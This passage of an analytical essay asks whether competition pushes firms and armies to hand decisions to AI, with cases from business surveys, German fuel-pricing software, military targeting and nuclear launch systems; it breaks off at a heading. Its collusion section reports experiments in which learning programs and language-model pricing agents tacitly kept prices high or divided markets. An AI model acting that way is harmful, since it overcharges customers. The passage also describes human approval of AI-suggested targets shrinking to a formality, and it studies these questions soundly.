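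Other sources give much higher numbers. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a provider of company payment cards whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census sample is probably the better guide to American business as a whole because it is far larger and includes the smallest employers. However, only about one firm in ten responds to the Census survey.

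All these figures measure use rather than delegation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of firms using AI said that it only helped people with tasks. At most a third of these firms, or about 6% of all firms, could therefore have handed any task over to AI completely, and most of those that did so handed over only a few.

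A firm can automate a task without delegating a decision. For example, a firm that replaces its translator with software may still have a person check every page before it goes to a customer.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, are closer to delegation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling agents that write software.

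These percentages don't show how many firms let an agent act without approval. A company may have a thousand coding agents and still require a programmer to accept each change, which is level 3 delegation. Another may have a single agent that refunds customers, with no one checking the refunds until the end of the month, which is level 4. To measure delegation, a survey would have to ask what an agent may do before a person reviews its work, how often people overrule it, and how much money it can spend.

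### Whether firms that use AI do better

More companies are using agents, but not many more are seeing a difference in their profits. McKinsey found that 37% of companies had seen AI affect their bottom line, according to Estrada (2026) in *The companies getting the most from AI*. The figure was almost the same in 2025, as Bada (2026) notes in *L'investissement IA grimpe, l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace*. It counts firms and doesn't measure how much each one gained, so the benefits to firms within the 37% could be growing.

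The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported even less effect. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average, and to reduce employment by 0.7%.

In Mumbai's textile mills, better management raised productivity by 17% in a year but didn't drive out the firms that went without it. By comparison, if only AI users got the extra 0.8% of output, their advantage would be under 0.3% a year. At that rate, selection alone would take about 1,700 years to raise their market share from 1% to 50%.

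That calculation shows how little pressure an average effect of this size would create, but it isn't a prediction. A few firms can have very large gains even when the average is small, and those firms could put great pressure on their competitors. The survey also dates from early 2026 or before, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

Executives' explanations for adopting AI are also not a reliable guide to its effects. According to the trade news site TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations with later outcomes. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. But early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

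Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so a link between AI use and growth wouldn't show that AI had caused the growth. In a test as good as the Indian experiment, researchers would give AI agents to randomly chosen firms, let some of those agents act without approval, and follow all the firms long enough to see which closed.

### AI as a normal technology

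In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what it has done for businesses. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI only as fast as people can make similar changes, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

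They also expect people to stay in control. They think that as machines do more of the routine work, more human work will consist of telling AI what to do, monitoring it and limiting it. They argue that firms have a commercial reason to control AI, because poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be worth using.

In the Indian experiment, management practices took months to introduce and were easily lost, and owners gave plant managers more authority as they became better able to check on them. Daily figures on stock, quality and output made it harder for managers to steal unnoticed. A typical owner went from visiting the factory every day to three times a week, and let the manager hire weavers, award small bonuses and plan maintenance. Review made delegation possible in these mills, whereas the competition argument treats it as a cost that firms will cut in order to delegate.

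The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that general AI would remove the bottlenecks their argument depends on. Adapting a factory to electric motors was slow because people had to design the new layout, learn the new routines and teach them to others. A machine that can do most human mental work could do much of this too. In Mumbai, it could have replaced the consultants, whose four months of help in each plant produced most of the improvement. New firms could also replace old ones that were too slow to change.

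This reply is persuasive about bottlenecks that consist of missing knowledge or labour, but less so about others. AI can't speed up the courts or abolish a tariff, and an owner who trusts nobody outside the family may need years of good results before trusting software.

The reply is also mainly about the speed of adoption. If AI could reorganise a firm in a week, the owner might use it to build better checks as well as to delegate more. Anyone arguing that fast adoption leads to a loss of control still has to show that firms with those checks would lose to firms without them.

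### The six tests

Most firms that adopted AI did so before they could see rivals gaining from it. If nine in ten firms have noticed no effect on productivity, few can have watched a competitor pull ahead because of AI, though some may fear that one will. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of American companies' annual filings in which AI risks were mainly legal and competitive. But companies list many risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filings are weak evidence of why anyone bought AI. In Mumbai, according to the consultants, the plants keenest to change were often those whose quality was getting worse, so they were responding to a problem, but not necessarily one caused by a rival.

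AI use has no obvious connection to the intensity of competition. Bonney and colleagues found that use was highest in information, professional services and finance, and lower in manufacturing, retail and wholesale. Shops compete fiercely on price, so AI use probably depends more on how much of the work is writing and analysis. The Indian case fits the claim better, since weak competition went together with weak management, but the experiment did not vary the amount of competition.

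The mills that went without the full treatment missed out on profit, but they survived. There isn't yet good evidence that refusing AI makes businesses less profitable or forces them to close. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying a product or feature that they could build with coding agents. Some software suppliers are therefore losing business, but this isn't a penalty for refusing AI, since a supplier can lose such a sale however much AI it uses.

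Most business use of AI is at depth levels 1 and 2. Levels 3 and 4 are likely becoming more common, because large companies are using more agents, but how much more common is unknown.

Most firms could still stop using AI fairly easily. Tabarrok reports that in the latest Census figures only 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their total employment, while 2.3% said it had increased it. So nearly all firms still employ about as many people as before, and could give them back the work AI now does. That will get harder if staff forget how to do it. The mills show that a firm can abandon a profitable practice almost by accident, when a manager leaves, and keep operating for years without it.

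Firms' goals have barely changed. Among firms that use AI, 45% use it for strategy and business development, a surprisingly high share for work so close to setting a firm's goals. But the executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is enough time to ask for advice on a plan and perhaps be swayed by it, but the owners and directors can still ignore the advice.

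## German petrol stations and pricing software

Delegation can also benefit a firm by weakening competition. In the early 2010s, European petrol retailers began buying software that sets pump prices automatically, based on the station's own prices and sales, its rivals' prices, its costs, the weather and the traffic. According to trade publications, the software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority within a minute, which made Germany a good place to study the software's effects.

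Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, analysed the prices of about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

### How the researchers identified adopters

Retailers and software suppliers keep their contracts secret, so the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. They looked at three things it ought to change: how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A sudden change in one measure could have another cause, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three changed within four weeks of each other.

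By this definition, 3,323 stations adopted the software, more than half of them in the spring or summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting it. That timing gives the definition some support, but some of the changes in the stations' behaviour were small. Among all stations whose response time changed, including some that didn't count as adopters, the average fell only from 64 minutes to 54, which is slow for automated pricing.

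Adopters also differed from other stations before they adopted. They were in more densely populated areas, had more competitors, and may have had better managers. To separate the effect of the software from these differences, the researchers used decisions made by the brands. If a brand's headquarters offers training or subsidies for new software, its stations become more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, then measured the effect of this predicted adoption.

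This method fails if, at the same time, a brand changed something else that affected margins. The researchers got similar results when they used local broadband quality instead of brand decisions, and found no effect when they substituted the decisions of an unrelated brand. But a simpler comparison without this correction showed almost no effect on margins, so the findings depend heavily on it.

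### What happened to margins

A station's margin here is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price. Stations without the software averaged 8.3 cents per litre.

| Situation | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No clear change |
| Adopter with competitors in its postcode | Up 0.9 cents (11%) |
| Postcode with two stations, one adopts | No clear change |
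| Postcode with two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents (38%) |

Average margins hardly changed at stations without local rivals that adopted the software, and their highest prices fell. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, these stations should have gained too. When only one of two rival stations adopted the software, the margin of the station that kept setting its own prices did not change significantly.

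Where both stations in a two-station postcode adopted pricing software, prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. This estimate is imprecise because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 such postcodes had two adopters by the end of 2018. The true increase in margins could plausibly be from under 1 cent to over 5 cents per litre.

The researchers later revised the list of behaviours they used to identify adopters, adding responses to oil prices and the weather. Using the revised list, two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adopters' margins rose by about 15%, and by almost 40% where all the stations in a small market adopted. In a 2024 talk advertised by the Marketing Science Institute, Ershov gave the second figure as 30%. The overall pattern has changed less than these estimates. In the published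 article, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted.

### How programs learn not to undercut

In two-station postcodes, margins didn't clearly rise until about a year after both stations adopted pricing software. The delay suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high, as programs had already done in a simulation. If they had simply been bad at competing, margins should have risen at once.

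Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other over and over again. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They used a method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score, Q, for each price p it could charge in each situation s. The situation is the set of prices that the firms charged last time. After each round the program updates the score:

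new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight the program gives to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but it sometimes tries another at random, especially early on. Because the score includes future profit, the program can learn that a price cut that raises profit now will lower it later, even though the formula has no term for cooperation.

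Suppose two stations, A and B, together sell 600 litres an hour. When their prices are equal, they split the customers evenly, but if one is a cent cheaper, it gets two thirds of the customers.

| Stage | Margins (A, B) | Hourly earnings (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 11 cents, 11 cents | €33, €33 |
| A undercuts B | 10 cents, 11 cents | €40, €22 |
| B matches the cut | 10 cents, 10 cents | €30, €30 |
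| Both return to high prices | 11 cents, 11 cents | €33, €33 |

A earns an extra €7 an hour until B responds. If B's manager takes six hours to notice, A gains €42. If B's program responds in five minutes, A gains only 58 cents. If both then stay at the lower price for two hours, A earns €6 less than it would have at the high price, so undercutting costs it more than €5 overall. After enough experiments like this, A's score for undercutting falls below its score for keeping the price high, and A stops undercutting. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs likewise punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

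In German postcodes with two petrol stations, when both adopted pricing software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they became no quicker to follow price increases. Where neither used the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about three days a month. This practically stopped where both used it.

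Nobody outside the industry knows whether the German programs used Q-learning. The only supplier that has published a description seems to have used a method that experiments less than Q-learning does. Assad and colleagues argue that such programs could still keep prices high if they plan several price changes ahead, because public price data let them detect and respond to a cut almost immediately.

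Q-learning is also slow. In the simulations, profits barely changed over the first 500,000 rounds, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors may be able to exploit such programs. Language models avoid the long training because they can follow written instructions in a market they have never seen. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had them set prices in simulated markets. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how far above it the prices were.

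*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which firms run by language models sold several products. The models remembered earlier rounds but couldn't message each other, yet they divided the market by specialising in different products.

These results may not carry over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical programs in very simple markets, whereas real firms have different models, instructions and information. Rivals that buy their software from the same supplier would have programs more like those in the experiments.

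### When rivals share a supplier

A shared supplier can also coordinate its customers more directly if it collects private data from all of them and uses it to advise each one. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Assad and colleagues couldn't tell whether neighbouring German stations had the same supplier. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that many German stations adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

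The best-known allegations concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, American renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved settlements in the case. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists dozens of landlords that settled, but not RealPage. The landlords deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. The court did not decide who was right.

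Public authorities have also brought cases. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports one landlord's settlement. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop its software from using competing landlords' private data to recommend current rents. Landlords could still use software to set rents.

If the allegations are true, the landlords kept separate owners, staff and buildings while one outside system influenced all their rents. In that case, the software linked the landlords to each other more than it merged with any one of them. This is a problem for the merger claim, which assumes that rivalry pushes each organisation to merge with its own AI, because firms that let the same system set their prices compete less. The result is closer to David Runciman's fear that corporations will stop fighting and start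 cooperating with each other and with AI, at other people's expense.

Regulators would find it harder to act against programs that learn independently to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries looks for communication between firms, so a firm that adopts such software on its own breaks no law. They suggest that authorities could test a program in a simulated market before firms use it, to see whether it punishes price cuts. A program is easier to test this way than a manager, although a language model might behave differently once its instructions change.

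### Delegation without a penalty for refusing

In the German results, a station that adopted pricing software alone gained nothing, but two stations gained if both adopted it. This is almost the opposite of the model in which both firms delegate and lose while customers benefit from lower prices. In Germany, drivers paid higher prices. Delegation could spread through such a market because it is profitable, even if no station would suffer by refusing.

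A station that refused the software might even benefit. If its neighbour's software raised prices, the station could keep its own price and win customers, or raise its price a little too. The German study found no change in the margins of stations that refused, but it had no sales figures, so these stations may have gained or lost customers.

A single station that refuses the software can also deprive its neighbours of higher margins, since margins rose only where every station adopted it. The neighbours and the software supplier would then have a reason to win that station over, perhaps with a discount. This is a kind of pressure, but it offers the station a share of the profits rather than threatening its survival.

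### The six tests

The timing of adoption counts against the claim. Most adopters bought the software around the time it became available, long before higher margins appeared. In 459 of the two-station postcodes, one station adopted before the other, and by the end of 2018 the second station had followed in only 69 of them (15%).

Stations that adopted the software faced more competition than other stations, as the intensity test requires. But stations with many competitors also have the most to gain from a truce on prices, so this doesn't show that the adopters acted out of fear.

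There is no sign that refusing the software was costly, but the study covers only about 18 months after the software's launch and doesn't report whether stations that refused it were more likely to close. In the speed race between trading firms, by contrast, a slow firm loses money almost every time prices move.

Pricing at many stations appears to have reached level 4 for depth. Suppliers say that most customers let the software run without human intervention. But it still sets only prices, and there is no evidence that its use has spread to decisions such as where to build stations. RealPage's software, which recommends rents, is formally at level 2.

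No study has followed stations that went back to setting prices by hand. But the German government has shown that it can restrict every station's pricing at once. Since April 2026, stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, although Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports many apparent violations. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first review found that prices had become steadier but probably not lower. The rule could discourage undercutting, because a station that cuts its price in the morning can't raise it again until noon, even if a rival matches the cut. dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the independent stations surveyed wanted to abolish the rule.

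The goals test gives a mixed result. Owners can tell the software to protect their market share or never to go below a certain price. But one supplier says that 80–90% of owners keep the default settings, so the supplier often decides how the software balances sales today against profit later. Some suppliers advertise that their software avoids price wars. Most owners would probably have chosen that anyway, and they can change the settings or cancel the contract.

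## Military targeting and nuclear launch

An army that falls behind its enemy can lose soldiers, territory and the state it defends, whereas a petrol station that refuses pricing software may lose nothing. So if competition forces organisations to delegate decisions to software anywhere, it should do so in war. Rival armies are giving software a growing part in choosing and attacking targets, but their governments have so far left the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people.

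### From detection to strike

American doctrine divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher under trees. An analyst or a program notices it (find), works out its coordinates (fix) and follows it if it moves (track). Staff then check that the launcher is a lawful target, estimate the danger to civilians, choose a weapon and ask a commander for approval (target). A crew or a drone attacks (engage), and analysts study new pictures to see whether the attack worked (assess).

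| Step | What software now does | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in images | 1 |
| Fix and track | Combines sensor reports and updates coordinates | 1 |
| Target | Ranks targets and proposes weapons | 2 |
| Engage (drone attack) | Steers a drone to a target that its pilot has chosen | 3 |
| Engage (missile defence) | Fires at incoming missiles while a crew watches | 4 |
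| Assess | Compares images from before and after | 1 |

A commander who approves every strike can still approve only the targets that earlier steps supply. If software has labelled a lorry as a launcher and nobody has checked the label, the commander's approval depends on a guess made at level 1.

Armies reached level 4 decades ago in missile defence, where a person may be too slow. The Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot missile battery can fire automatically at incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, but the US Army kept the automatic mode.

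### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The founding memo also referred to keeping an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which puts reports from satellites, drones and radar on one map. Staff can go from spotting a target to choosing a weapon on the same screen.

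*Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes how an American army corps used Maven in exercises. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed about 2,000.

Katrina Manson (2024) reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that soldiers in the same corps recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. But with Maven, one officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

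In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people who were better than the AI at a task usually improved on its results. Soldiers should therefore catch many of Maven's mistakes if they have time to look. Manson describes a quick rhythm of "Accept. Accept. Accept." as the officer agrees with the software.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported that week that Maven, which by then used Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to fire.

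Officially, then, Maven was at level 2. The Pentagon has not published how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions or how long they spent on each, so outsiders can't tell whether it operated at that level in practice.

One strike on the first day hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people. According to The New York Times, a preliminary military inquiry found that officers had relied on outdated intelligence, which still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. Officials told the newspaper that the mistake was probably human, not AI's. A quick review would have been unlikely to catch it in either case, because an officer with 45 seconds can confirm that the coordinates match the database but needs longer to discover that the database is wrong.

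### How approval becomes a formality

The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year there. The system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a second system, Lavender, which rated how likely individual people were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people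 were on it by mistake.

The army rejected this account and told The Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

In both accounts, a person approves each target, but the accounts differ on whether that person really examines the target first. A rule requiring an examination doesn't prove that one took place, because officers in a hurry may not follow it, and testimony from six anonymous officers can't establish how the whole army worked.

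At the reported 20 seconds per name, one analyst could review 37,000 names in 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days would finish in just over three weeks. Israel had called up roughly 300,000 reservists. Few of them could read raw intelligence, but the army could probably have found or trained 100 who could.

The same calculation for Iran gives 500 hours of work for 1,000 targets, or 21 officers on duty at any moment of the day. So a half-hour review was possible despite the software's speed, but commanders would have had to assign more people to it or wait. Abraham's sources recalled commanders who constantly demanded more targets, which suggests that the hurry came more from their own side than from Hamas's use of computers.

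Extra analysts help only if they can see the evidence behind a target's score, such as phone records. Without it, an analyst can't check much even in half an hour. Analysts also have more reason to approve a target than to clear one, because an analyst who wrongly clears a militant may have to answer for a later attack, whereas the army may never learn that an approved target was a civilian. In the earlier example of the $2 check, a firm stopped checking when other people bore most of the loss, and in Gaza people outside the army bear nearly all of the loss when a civilian is wrongly approved as a target.

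### Drones that steer themselves

In Ukraine, software takes over during the attack itself. A pilot flies a small explosive drone over a video link, which enemy jamming often cuts in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good. The drone's software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even after the pilot's screen goes blank.

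Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about four drones to make three hits, down from 20. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but even half the improvement would matter to an army that is short of pilots and drones.

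This is level 3 delegation, because the pilot chooses the target before the software acts. Once the link fails, the pilot can't call the drone off if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, so the pilot has lost less control than the word "autonomous" might suggest. Developers are working on drones that search an area and pick targets themselves, which would be a bigger change.

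Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The pilot's commands travel through the cable, where jammers can't interfere with them. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, so it hasn't made guidance software unnecessary. Still, these drones show that a rival's move can leave more than one possible response, since they let both armies get around jamming without delegating control to software.

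### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which was in force when the Iran campaign began, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify those levels. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. Crew-supervised missile defences are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

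In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that came close to adopting the pressure claim as policy. In it, he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

Anthropic, whose contract with the department was worth $200 million according to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*, would not accept the new wording. In a statement of 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, and he offered to help improve it.

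The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that worked without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate terms. Officially, neither side wanted such weapons, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out a use in advance or whether the law and the department's own policy should be the only limits.

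Rival suppliers were more accommodating. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. OpenAI's published terms allow all lawful purposes but forbid using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is looser than Anthropic's, because the directive doesn't require human approval of every attack. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract holds the department to the policies in force when it signed, and that its models run in the cloud, so they can't power a weapon that has to work without a connection.

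The competition argument predicts this outcome, since the customer could still get the product after one firm refused. But the heaviest penalty came from the customer rather than a competitor. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If the customer had lacked such powers, Anthropic would have lost only one contract.

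Two courts have since reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish the company for refusing its terms. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

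Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

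### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

A state has reason to automate nuclear retaliation because a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can give an order. Its surviving missiles may then never be launched, and an enemy who expects this may be tempted to strike first. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared such an attack from American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which they believed could reach Moscow in less than ten minutes.

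Their answer was Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground tremors of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checks whether it can still reach the high command.
3. If it detects explosions and gets no answer from the high command, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
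4. The officers launch special rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and decided against it. Perimeter therefore stopped at level 3, although the officers would have had little information and only minutes to act on it. The leaders delegated authority in advance mostly to other people.

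In the model of two competing sellers, an owner gains from handing decisions to a program only if the rival knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have deterred anyone in that way. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, thought it served to calm the country's own leaders. If warned of an attack, they could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

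Waiting is valuable because warnings can be false. On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

The risk from even a rare fault adds up over the life of a nuclear arsenal. If an automatic system had a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, it would have almost a 5% chance of doing so within 50 years. Officers who stopped nine out of ten of these mistakes would cut that to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a state would need a very large gain in deterrence to justify the higher risk.

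Other states have arranged for people rather than a machine to decide whether to retaliate if their leaders are killed. From 1961 to 1990, the United States always had an aircraft in the air carrying a general who could take over command. British prime ministers write letters by hand for the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines to open if the government has ceased to exist.

The idea of full automation persists. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles would leave an American president too little time to decide, and that an automated response might be the solution. Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre and had earlier run Project Maven, strongly favoured military AI but said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

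### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. China took longer to make a public commitment. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 China did not sign a non-binding declaration at a summit in Seoul calling for human control over all actions concerning nuclear use. GZERO Media describes months of Chinese resistance to nuclear talks of any kind.

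That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. China's summary was similar. This is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president could keep sole authority to launch while relying on AI to determine whether an attack was under way. With ten minutes to decide, the president might have no way to check the AI's assessment.

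The agreement was also easy to make. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI. A year earlier, experts had told Breaking Defense that a deal on nuclear command would be "low-hanging fruit" for the two governments. A promise not to do what neither side wants to do is poor evidence that states can hold back under pressure. Perimeter is better evidence, because Soviet leaders felt that pressure and still put officers in the bunker. Russia has not joined the Western states' promise.

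Agreement on conventional weapons has been harder to reach. The United States and China both declined to join the declaration on responsible use at a military AI summit in A Coruña in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Trump and Xi took up the subject twice later in the year. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the AI measures have no means of enforcement or verification and would not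 restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to prevent accidents and misunderstandings between rivals.

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a much larger step. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first commitment would cover every target that Maven recommends, but the second might permit a president to order a campaign and leave software to choose each target, since a person would have launched the operation.

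Bessent was speaking to CNBC, and neither version appears in China's official account of the talks. The account's only line on AI, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), calls for better communication, preventing security risks, and keeping AI "always under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed worldwide rules.

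Even a signed agreement to require human approval for strikes would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a person or a program approved a strike. The two sides would have to trust each other's word or let foreign inspectors read their military software, and either government could still remove the human approval step overnight with an update.

### Why restraint has held for nuclear weapons

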